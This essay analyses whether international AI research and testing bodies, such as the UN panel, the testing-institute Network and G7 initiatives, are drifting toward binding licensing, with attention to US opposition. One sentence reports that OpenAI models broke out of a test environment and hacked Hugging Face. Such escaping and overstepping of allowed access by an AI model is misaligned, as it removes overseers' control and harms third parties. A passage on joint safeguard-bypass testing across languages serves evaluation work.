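# Do preparatory international AI bodies grow into binding control over AI development?

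## The objection and the bodies it is aimed at

Several international bodies now study artificial intelligence (AI) for governments. Their members write scientific assessments, compare ways of testing AI models and meet to discuss policy. These are preparatory bodies, meaning that governments set them up to research, measure, test or assess before any binding rules exist, and give them no power to order a company or a state to do anything. A body's mandate is the list of tasks and powers that its member states have formally given it.

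Critics, most prominently in the United States government, expect the mandates of these bodies to grow until they lead to licensing, meaning a rule that an activity such as training or releasing an AI model needs official permission first. History can't settle the part of this dispute that concerns values, but it can help us assess the forecast about institutions, because governments have long been founding preparatory bodies for nuclear energy, finance, food and disease.

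### What the bodies do, and why they come first

The newest and most disputed of these bodies belong to the United Nations (UN). In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel on AI, similar to the existing panels on climate change and atomic radiation, and a recurring policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's expertise. The General Assembly approved both by consensus in August 2025, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The panel was to have 40 members offering independent insight into AI's opportunities, risks and effects (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and others exchange views.

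An older assessment, the International AI Safety Report, has a similar purpose. More than 100 independent experts write it under a mandate from 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. They record where scientists agree and disagree. Britain hosts the report's secretariat, or permanent staff. Its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described the report to the UN Security Council in September 2025. The UN's automatic transcript of the session, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), covers his remarks and those of the ministers who followed.

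Separately, several governments have founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. To compare their methods, these institutes have formed a network, called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) since December 2025.

There is also research on verification, which means checking whether a party does what it has promised. Bengio told the Council that countries may not trust each other, so agreements between them need to be verifiable. The tools for verifying promises about AI, in software and in hardware, are still in development. In one proposal, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a large data centre. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether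 the chip is in use but not what it is computing. The example comes from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. He takes his models from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear inspections, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits who may have nuclear weapons.

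Supporters want this work done before binding rules are written because they think nobody could yet write the rules well. Belfield points out that regulators often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Existing laws therefore use the amount of computation that went into training as a proxy. Without verification, a rule also burdens only the parties that honestly comply. Bengio concluded that governments should plan for several possible futures because experts cannot say which will come.

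This case for going slowly comes with an expectation about what follows. António Guterres, then UN Secretary-General, told the Council that the panel and the dialogue would "connect science, policy and practice". A few minutes later, with mainly military uses in mind, he called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks". Critics start from these two statements and ask what the studies, if they are a preparation, are meant to prepare for.

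### The argument in five steps

Opponents usually put the argument into a phrase, such as "drift" or "scheme of control". Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. Governments create a body to study or test AI. It gains staff, money and an expertise that few national ministries can match.
2. The staff, together with the member states that favour regulation, ask for more tasks.
3. Outputs that began as voluntary, such as test methods, reporting formats and safety thresholds, become what regulators and customers expect of every serious developer.
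4. A crisis creates a demand for action, and the body is the institution with a plan ready.
5. Permission to develop advanced AI becomes the norm.

All five are empirical claims, though some are easier to establish than others. It is almost self-evident that a new body acquires staff and expertise, and both opponents and supporters can accept this. Budget requests, proposals and votes can show whether the staff then campaign for a larger mandate. Political scientists have theories of why bureaucracies try to grow, but a motive to grow is weak evidence of success, since member states can refuse.

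A rule that is voluntary in law is de facto binding when the consequences of refusing it are too severe to accept in practice. To show that this has happened, a critic has to identify the consequence (a lost market, a closed bank account, a refused export licence) and somebody who complied because of it. Widespread use of a standard is not enough to prove this, because people also adopt standards that they find useful.

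Events in 2026 gave the claim about crises an early test. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software, and other laboratories disclosed incidents of their own. Ahead of the UN General Assembly in September, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries urged binding safety measures for advanced AI. The United States and China did not join them (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). So the crisis did produce the demand that critics predict, but the two countries whose consent matters most refused immediately. A few months is too short a time to show whether the demand or the refusal will last.

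The final claim, that permission becomes the norm, is a prediction that depends on all the others. If the growth of staff is certain and each of the four remaining steps is 70 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a one in four chance of happening (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24). These figures are only an illustration, but they show why a series of plausible steps need not make the final result probable. A critic can answer that a one in four chance of worldwide licensing is a large risk to take for the sake of some shared test methods. That answer also assumes that licensing would be bad, which the history of international organisations cannot establish.

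### What Kratsios and Trump have said

The argument's chief spokesman is Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In a speech to the Security Council on 24 September 2025, he rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to Klare. He said the path to a good future lay in the freedom of citizens, the cooperation of statesmen and the sovereignty of nations, and he listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said hold back progress. The Lexington Institute, a sympathetic think tank, summed up his message in *Kratsios On AI*: the UN was not going to dictate American AI policy.

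Kratsios went further at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In the White House text of his speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he complained that the summits had changed their theme from safety to action to impact without much changing their spirit, and he named the UN's Global Dialogue as a forum with "a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that worries about risk "become excuses for bureaucratic management and centralization". He also said that international efforts on AI were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination", and that neither kind was worth joining. This leaves out a third possibility, that a body might produce something useful, such as a reliable test, without taking any decision away from its members. To answer this, a critic has to argue that useful bodies do not stay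 harmless.

On 23 September 2026, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", A News reported. According to MeriTalk, a news service on government technology, he added, "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator." MeriTalk also reported that he supported international discussion of emerging technologies while warning about where it might lead, which makes this the clearest official statement of the objection as a forecast. His earlier speeches offer little evidence for that forecast. Neither the 2025 statement nor the New Delhi address mentioned a body that had grown in the way he fears. His historical comparison in New Delhi was nuclear power, which he said was "abandoned and left unrealized" for decades because of fear. That is an example of overcaution, which could have come from national governments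 as easily as from an international body.

President Donald Trump has been blunter. On 22 September 2026 he told the General Assembly that proposals for international oversight were a "globalist scheme" to control what he had begun to call superintelligence. He said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" (quoted in Roytburg). On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). In the same speech he granted that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

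The administration opposes standing international institutions that claim authority to govern AI, but it does not refuse all international cooperation. Four days before the Shenzhen speech, the United States and nine partner countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, a framework for protecting sensitive technologies, infrastructure and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

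### Who decides, or whether to brake at all

Two different complaints run together in these speeches, and they need different evidence.

The sovereignty-first complaint is about who decides. Kratsios said in New Delhi that AI governance "must be local", and at the UN in 2026 he told other governments to legislate for their own people as the American people's representatives would for theirs. His position still allows substantial regulation. In New Delhi he called policies that safeguard the public interest "necessary to earn the public's trust in AI", and he favoured regulation by sector and by use. He later listed testing and evaluation with the leading AI companies among his government's achievements. So he accepts model testing, the central activity of preparatory work, when a national government runs it. The administration is also worried about capture. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025,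 as CSIS describes it, warned that the Chinese Communist Party was gaining influence over international governance efforts.

American export policy is in tension with this complaint. CSIS reads the administration's export programme as an attempt to set de facto standards by spreading American technology, and the order behind the programme mentions governance models as well as products. A small country that builds its public services on American systems may acquire rules its parliament never debated. Kratsios anticipated this concern in New Delhi, saying that American firms would build infrastructure that the buyer then owns, without "imposing global standards or pursuing vendor-lock-in". De facto binding rules can come from a supplier as easily as from an international secretariat, and it remains to be seen whether American firms will avoid imposing them.

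Accelerationists object to restraint on AI development itself, regardless of who imposes it. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, set out this objection in detail in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He favors "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to research and develop new algorithmic capabilities, over the precautionary principle, under which a regulator must approve a technology before people may use it. He argues that precaution causes harms that nobody sees, because some products never appear, prices are higher, there are fewer jobs, and society misses the lessons that the forbidden trial and error would have taught. Like Kratsios, he points to nuclear technology, where he thinks regulation ruined the learning curve. He also argues that many nations would never agree to forgo capabilities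 their adversaries are developing, so a global regulatory authority is "both unwise and unlikely to work".

Thierer is less absolute than the label suggests. He accepts that precaution may be right for particular uses, such as police systems built on facial recognition, and to some degree for lethal autonomous weapons. He also wants constant communication between countries, developers and professional bodies, and recommends soft law, meaning informal rules, norms and agreements. Much of what a preparatory body does would be acceptable to him. This is a weak point on the objection's own logic, because binding rules are supposed to grow out of soft law.

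Thierer's later work makes the same complaint about both international and domestic regulation. In a December 2023 podcast, he discussed the danger of a global AI regulator and why he prefers rules by sector to general licensing, according to his summary on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2023). Before the Joint Economic Committee of Congress, Thierer (2024) urged a national policy in favour of innovation. A running list of his writings on the blog (Technology Liberation Front, 2022, updated to April 2025) includes testimony against a state AI bill in Connecticut and a letter urging Virginia's governor to oppose another.

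An example separates the two complaints. Suppose Congress required a federal permit for every large training run in the United States. Someone who cares only about sovereignty would have no objection in principle, but Thierer would object as before. If the Senate instead consented to a treaty with the same requirement, the accelerationist would still object, while the defender of sovereignty would have to decide whether a country that freely consents is exercising its sovereignty or losing it. The speeches do not settle this. Kratsios and Trump draw on both complaints. In the September 2026 speech, Kratsios used Thierer's phrase "permissionless innovation", and in Shenzhen Trump opposed globalist regulation and anything else that would control or stifle the technology.

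The history of international bodies is most relevant to the complaint about sovereignty. It matters to an accelerationist only for judging how likely one particular brake on AI development is.

Thierer's futility argument is also in tension with the fear of drift. He says limits on computing power would be very hard to enforce because digital code is intangible and much AI research needs only ordinary hardware. If so, a licensing regime might burden the firms that obey it but would hardly control AI development. Belfield, by contrast, thinks licensing the most advanced models is feasible as long as they continue to depend on very large amounts of computation. He argues that the largest training runs need "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure", and that many steps in the chip supply chain have between one and three companies. He projected in 2024 that a single run in 2030 might draw five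 gigawatts, about as much as the largest nuclear plants supply. The objection is most serious if he is right that licensing is feasible.

### Supporters who expect growth

Belfield also matters to the argument because he approves of nearly the same sequence that critics describe. His proposed International AI Agency would begin with the first evaluations of advanced models and grow out of the network of institutes. Governments would develop safeguards through the series of AI summits, the agency would begin to monitor compliance, and its staff would then try out audits and inspections of data centres. Within each country, the duty to notify the government of a planned training run could become a duty to submit a risk assessment, and "in time" regulators might have to approve the run in advance. He calls the path "incremental, iterative and moderate". He also offers a mechanism, since he expects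 such structures, once they exist, to develop "internal incentives and pressures" to tighten weak rules, align standards and prevent free-riding.

This statement very plainly supports the objection, but its weight is limited. It is one scholar's sketch of a process that he expects to take years or decades. National regulators would issue the permits, and the agency would harmonise and monitor their regimes. Almost every stage depends on governments passing laws or signing agreements.

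Officials have said related things in less detail. At the Security Council in 2025, Panama's foreign minister welcomed the UN panel and dialogue as a concrete step, then said the world urgently needed an international regulatory framework for developing and deploying AI. Bengio, who later became co-chair of the UN panel, endorsed international red lines in the briefing where he presented the safety report, and said governments must have "substantial visibility and control" over the technology. These are the friendly states and sympathetic experts described in the objection's second step, and they make their requests in public.

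Replying for the UN, Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for technology, called it a misrepresentation to say that the organisation was getting into regulation. "These are not top-down power grabs in terms of regulation," he said in NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, adding that regulation would stay with sovereign jurisdictions. This accurately describes the new bodies' present mandates. It does not answer critics who predict that the bodies will drift toward binding control, because they already concede that the bodies start out harmless.

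A better reply distinguishes mission creep from authorised expansion. In mission creep, a body's tasks or influence grow beyond its mandate without a fresh decision by its members, whereas in authorised expansion the member states themselves decide on the growth, by vote, amendment or new treaty. If governments find a testing network useful and give it inspectors, they have changed their minds, and there is nothing underhand in that. On this view, Belfield's path would be authorised expansion throughout, and his supporters could defend it openly, like any other policy.

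Critics have two answers. The first is that a government that agrees to ten modest changes one at a time may end up with an arrangement it would have rejected as a single proposal. It can opt out at each change, but doing so may get harder every time as its officials, companies and allies arrange their affairs around the body. The second is that the rules can constrain states that never agreed to them. Belfield's plan includes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state without a certified regulatory regime could not import the most advanced chips. Members would have consented to this agreement, but a state outside it would have to adopt their rules or do without the chips.

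### Four questions for any body

Consent therefore has to be examined at each stage and for each party. The dispute can be settled with evidence by asking four questions about the history of a particular institution.

1. What could the body require of anyone at the start, and what could it require later?
2. Who made the change: the member states by a formal decision, the secretariat, or some outside party?
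3. Did the change reach parties that had not consented to it?
4. What stopped further growth?

The first question establishes the size of the change, so that a bigger budget or a longer report is not counted as a new power. The second separates mission creep from authorised expansion. It also allows for a case that fits neither term well, in which another organisation, or a powerful state acting alone, attaches a penalty to a voluntary output. The third tests whether rules are binding in practice. Answering it requires looking at what happened to those who refused, because a body's founding documents are of little help.

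The fourth is included because people remember the institutions that grew. A body that closed or stalled at its first modest task is just as much evidence about preparatory bodies, and governments may be able to build in the obstacle that stopped it (a veto, a missing signature, a lack of money) on purpose.

The strongest evidence for the objection would be a body whose staff expanded its powers without a vote, applied them to parties that had never agreed, and faced nothing that could stop them. A body that gained powers only by treaty, held them only over signatories, and expanded no further when they declined would be strong evidence against it. Many real institutions probably fall between the two, as does the agency Belfield imagines. It would start with no power to require anything and end up monitoring every large training run, with governments voting for each increase in its powers.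 Yet it would also reach states that had not joined, because they need chips. Belfield names one thing that could stop it. If larger training runs no longer produced better models, or developers learned to spread the work over many small sites, the case for the whole scheme would become, in his words, "much less motivating".

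## The international network of AI testing institutes, 2024 to 2026

Belfield's agency is hypothetical, but the network of institutes he would build it from has existed since 2024. After two years, we can't yet tell how the Network will end up, but we can check whether it has acquired any power and what happened when one of its members proposed a more ambitious group elsewhere.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

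At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, hoping to link their testing institutes in a network. They set no rules for AI companies and committed to little beyond working together. In November 2024 the United States hosted the network's launch in San Francisco and became its first chair. The members agreed to work on research, testing and guidance, and to involve countries at different stages of development.

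The ten members are the United States, Canada, Britain, France, the European Union, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not join as separate members, while Kenya joined without having signed. China is not a member.

The Network appears to have no treaty, permanent staff or common budget. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the British government described members who meet and exchange knowledge, and it named no secretariat or fund. One member coordinates the Network. Governments fund their own national institutes. In December 2026, for example, Canada gave its AI Safety Institute $2 million for research on cyber defence, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The Network therefore departs from the first step of the objection,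 because the staff, money and growing expertise stay with the members.

### The joint tests

The Network's most concrete early work was a series of joint tests, in which several institutes evaluated the same models and compared the results. For the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to make things up when answering from a supplied text. They reported that small differences in method could change the results. The wording of a prompt, for example, or the amount of randomness the tester allows in the model's answers, can change the same model's score.

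In 2025 Singapore's institute led a larger exercise on safeguards in different languages. Members put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and by type of harm. The testers also compared grading by human reviewers with grading by another AI model, and found that the AI grader was more reliable in some cases than in others.

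A third exercise, also in 2025, tested AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Singapore led the part on leaked information and fraud, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. The participants said they were mainly studying how to run such tests, since the methods were so new, and they did not set out to rank the models.

No institute used these exercises to decide whether a company could release a model. In the first two, the testers used models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download, so they did not need the developer's permission. Because scores shifted with minor choices of method, they would be a poor basis for a permit, which is a reason to doubt that licensing is close. The shifting scores also give governments a good reason to agree on one method, and critics regard such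 agreement as the start of the drift toward binding control.

### A new name and guidance for evaluators

In December 2025 the Network's members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and dropped "safety" from its name. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported from a draft document that the change reflected a "re-focus" of priorities. The British government, which became the Network's coordinator at the same time, also used the word "re-focus" and attributed the change to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

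Neither account names a project that the members gave up. Their joint tests had been largely about method from the beginning, so the new name describes much of the old work fairly well. The clearer change is that members no longer take for granted that a test should start from a possible harm, as a safety institute's tests normally do. In February 2026, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), listed as an open question whether evaluators should use "risk models", meaning theories of how what they measure could lead to real-world harm. Some participants pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk, for example when a tester runs a model on a public benchmark.

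The February document also set out eight points on which the members agreed:

1. Evaluators should decide what they are evaluating for before they design a test.
2. They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
3. They should choose settings that suit the purpose, such as a model's best possible performance or its performance in ordinary use.
4. They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited.
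5. They should describe each evaluation separately in their reports.
6. They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
7. They should estimate the uncertainty in their results and design tests that resemble real use.
8. They should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently across them.

Most researchers would accept these points as good practice in any experimental field. Besides risk models, the members had left harder questions open, including what to test first when money and people are short and how much of a test to publish when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. They also disagreed about how flexible report templates should be. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems, including the software around a model, but not on how to do it.

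The Network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul during another research conference. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, keep logs and fix errors. Member institutes answered some of the February questions in their own papers. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible but withholding details about weapons, hacking data and ways around safeguards. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. The members plan to work on agents next.

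Neither document sets requirements for developers. The members wrote the July guidance for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test companies' models, who are free to ignore it. A company that tests its own models could follow the advice, but it has no duty to do so, to report its results to the Network or to give anyone access to a model. The French advice does indicate that consequences could come from outside the Network, where someone, possibly a regulator, may use an evaluation to make a decision.

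American officials have presented the Network as a place to promote American methods. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, credited CAISI with founding the Network. It said American participation was meant to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also promised to keep advocating for US interests there, and said the consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work. NIST has an obvious reason to present the Network this way, since it answers to an administration that distrusts international governance. But AISI gave the claim of influence some independent support when it described the July guidance as building on existing publications, "most notably NIST AI 800-2", a NIST document on evaluation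 practice.

NIST published its account of the Network on 13 February 2026, the same month that Kratsios dismissed international efforts on AI as either symbolic or a loss of sovereignty. NIST describes the Network as neither, and CAISI belongs to the same administration as Kratsios. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the administration objects to bodies that could overrule it and sees little danger of that from a group of measurement experts.

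### The French proposal at the G7

France tested that tolerance in 2026, when it held the presidency of the G7, a group of seven large democracies in which the EU also takes part. The group's digital ministers, including the American representative, met in Paris on 29 May. In the G7 (2026) *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology*, they agreed to start discussions with members of the Network and the OECD to help governments better understand and compare each other's frameworks for assessing AI risk. SecurityWeek reported that at the leaders' summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron urged wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for an international forum to draw up guardrails. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July.

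France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, then held ministerial meetings in September and October to win support for a high-level working group. Its members would assess the security of the most advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme* (2026), published in Canada's L'Écho de Laval in September, described the planned group as a body responsible for AI safety.

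The statement that followed the October meeting was more cautious. France issued it on 20 October as a chair's statement, so the other governments had not approved it as a joint text. The Japanese news article *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) summarised it from the Japanese government's provisional translation. The French presidency called for a coordinated approach to identifying risks and sharing information about incidents. It recommended using existing work, including the Network's, in voluntary cooperation with developers. It mentioned a high-level group only as one option, to coordinate four existing G7 channels on digital policy, cybersecurity, financial supervision and foreign affairs.

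Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reported more agreement than this, including a decision to consider common methods for assessing AI risks. In early November Le Hénanff told the French Senate that her effort had failed. She said the United States was not ready to issue a joint statement with the other six countries and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment, according to topontiki.gr's *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στην G7* (2026), a Greek account of Politico Europe's reporting.

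An anonymous White House official gave Politico Europe a different reason, calling the proposal a vaguely defined framework and expressing concern about unnecessary bureaucracy, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026). The official pointed instead to the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's initiative to bring government and industry together. The complaint about vagueness has some basis, because Le Hénanff described a group that would assess models, while the October statement described one that would connect existing committees. Negotiation could still make the proposal precise, and asking the others to wait leaves room for that in a way that dismissing the group as needless bureaucracy does not.

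Le Hénanff proposed resuming the talks in December. The G7 had announced no such group by 4 December, and she had little time left, because the United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. Canada was still pressing for a "global technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations about it. When reporters asked on 3 December whether the board would go ahead, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said only that Canada was working with its allies.

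Governments that want more cooperation have also begun to work around the G7. On 9 November, Macron brought together governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, to call for independent assessments and better incident reporting. The developers committed to disclosing known risks and planning ways to interrupt their models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions.

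Britain is more ambitious. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a larger group that includes China, to agree a "pact" on common AI standards at its summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, another Greek account of Politico's reporting. He would need the approval of both Washington and Beijing. This resembles the second step of the objection, and Britain also coordinates the Network. But Burnham is asking openly, as a head of government, and through the G20.

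### A distributed network, or an overseer by another route

Some people who favour strong controls on AI would still prefer a network to a new central institution. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) responds to the leaders' appeal of September 2026, which by his count more than 30 countries had signed. The signatories wanted mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and incident reporting, and proposed exploring a new international institution to set standards and enable verification. Komaitis calls the testing and reporting essential but has doubts about the institution.

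Komaitis takes the internet as his model. Separate organisations write its technical standards, allocate its addresses and coordinate its names, and none of them runs the whole. He also points to computer security. After the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet in 1988, an American centre for responding to such attacks opened, but it did not become a global authority. Governments, companies and universities set up their own response teams, and in 1990 a forum called FIRST began connecting them. Komaitis wants AI institutes to develop in a similar way, so that an evaluation in London can be compared with one in Nairobi. He expects local researchers to notice problems with language or public services that a distant laboratory would miss. A government with its own experts would also depend less on AI companies for evidence about their products.

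Komaitis's plan answers the sovereignty-first complaint in a way that Kratsios might partly accept, since each country would make its own decisions. Komaitis admits that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and his plan demands more than the word "network" suggests. It needs common standards for evaluation and reporting, controlled access to companies' models, and accreditation to show that institutes can handle advanced systems safely. Someone has to grant the accreditation, and an institute that fails to get it could lose its access. The plan may therefore need an authority over the testing institutes, even though it avoids a global overseer of AI developers.

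The internet is also a weak precedent for the worry that voluntary AI testing standards will become impossible to refuse. Internet standards are voluntary, but a network that rejects the common protocols cannot exchange data with the rest. AI testing creates no such technical pressure, because a model works whether or not anyone has tested it by an agreed method. Any compulsion would have to come from a government, a customer or an insurer.

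One objection is that common test methods can become conditions for entering a market without any vote. Suppose ten institutes agree on how to test whether a model can help someone break into computers. A regulator in one market then accepts only results obtained by that method, and a government department copies the requirement into its contracts. A developer that wants to sell there must use the method, although no legislature has debated it. Governments gave voluntary food standards a comparable force through a trade treaty.

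At present, the most plausible way for the Network's guidance to become binding is through the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. A regulator deciding what counts as the state of the art could reasonably consult guidance endorsed by ten governments' institutes, including the EU's own. The French presidency's October statement also listed the Network's work alongside that of European and international standards bodies. Legislators voted for the AI Act, but it refers to methods that other people would write later. An American company had no say in the Act or the methods, and would have to comply to sell its model in Europe.

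The Network's guidance could still become binding in practice, but it has existed only since July 2026, and there is no known case of a developer losing a market or a contract for ignoring it. The February principles are so general that a serious evaluator would struggle to violate them. AISI's outline of the July guidance covers how to measure a model's abilities but includes no score above which a model would be too dangerous to release. The case that the guidance is becoming binding would be much stronger if the members published such a threshold, or if a regulator cited the guidance when refusing a model.

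### What the four questions show

The Network's members have moved from comparing test results to publishing advice, but the Network still cannot require anything of anyone. The members made these changes themselves, although the published accounts mention no formal vote, and the Network has no separate staff that could have pushed them to do so. Its new name narrowed its stated purpose, so the shift is hard to describe as mission creep.

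The Network's methods have not been shown to bind anyone who did not consent to them. If they become binding on others, it will probably be because a regulator adopts them, as the European case suggests, and the regulator might not consult the Network's members.

It is harder to say what stopped the Network from growing further, because no member appears to have asked it to do more. The American refusal stopped a different group, at the G7. The Network itself is limited by its lack of money and staff, and by its reliance on agreement among members who want different things. The United States supplies much of its technical material but opposes any move towards international regulation. If the United States left in protest at a drift towards regulation, the Network would lose much of its expertise, but also the member most likely to object to a larger mandate.

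## The United States: from voluntary model tests to government orders

The Network cannot stop anyone from releasing a model, but its member governments might. The United States is the best place to test the claim that evaluation leads to licensing, because most of the leading developers are there. For 18 days in June 2026, its government also required a licence before foreigners could use two AI models. The strength of the objection depends on how far model testing led to this requirement.

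### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside NIST, which develops measurement methods and has no power to regulate AI companies. In 2024 the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover the other leading developers or provide for public access to the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

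Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, thought this was the start of regulation. In November 2024, the week the Network first met in San Francisco, he wrote to the attorney general about NIST AI 800-1, a document on preventing the misuse of advanced models. In the letter, excerpted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, Cruz wrote that the document was "expected to act as a regulatory framework" for companies designing AI. He also alleged that a British non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had helped shape it and had lobbied in Washington without registering as a foreign agent, and he asked the Justice Department to investigate.

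Cruz's evidence was that the document cited the Centre several times, that the Centre had commented on government consultations, and that it belonged to a consortium advising the institute. If so, a foreign research group had some influence on an American text. That does not show that anyone would enforce the text, and in the passages his committee published, Cruz named no agency that planned to.

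His complaint about procedure was stronger. In April 2024 the administration had agreed with Britain to align how the two countries evaluate models, and in September it had signed an international treaty on AI. It had not shown Congress the British agreement or sent the treaty to the Senate for ratification, the step by which a state agrees to be bound by a treaty it has signed. Taking on commitments without a vote is what critics of mission creep describe, but an agreement between two governments on test methods does not oblige companies to do anything.

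Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that year. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, joint research and best practice.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older ones to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators could see what the models themselves could do. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed for testing in classified settings.

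An administration hostile to AI regulation expanded the programme that Cruz had treated as a precursor to regulation. Participation stayed voluntary, and CAISI said the purpose was to help companies improve their products and help the government understand them. So far this supports only the first step of the objection, the growth of expertise.

### Executive Order 14409

The next major change was Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. He had cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he disliked an earlier version of the text. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026).

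The earlier text gave the government up to 90 days to review a model before release, and the final one gives it 30. Companies had argued that the longer period would slow them down. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), the 90-day review would have been voluntary, like the final one. The Next Web reported that it would have been mandatory and given the government formal authority to evaluate models. If The Next Web is right, the White House seriously considered something close to licensing and then backed away from it. If EDUCAUSE is right, the White House only shortened a voluntary review.

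The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, and its director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies, and can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that organisations such as hospitals, banks and utilities can strengthen their defences early.

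The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell what score would make a model "covered", or check whether the government applies the same standard to every company. Officials share assessments with developers only where they think it appropriate.

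Officials cannot use this framework to block a model's release. Under Section 3(c), that part of the order cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Companies can decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warned that the framework would have gaps if major developers did.

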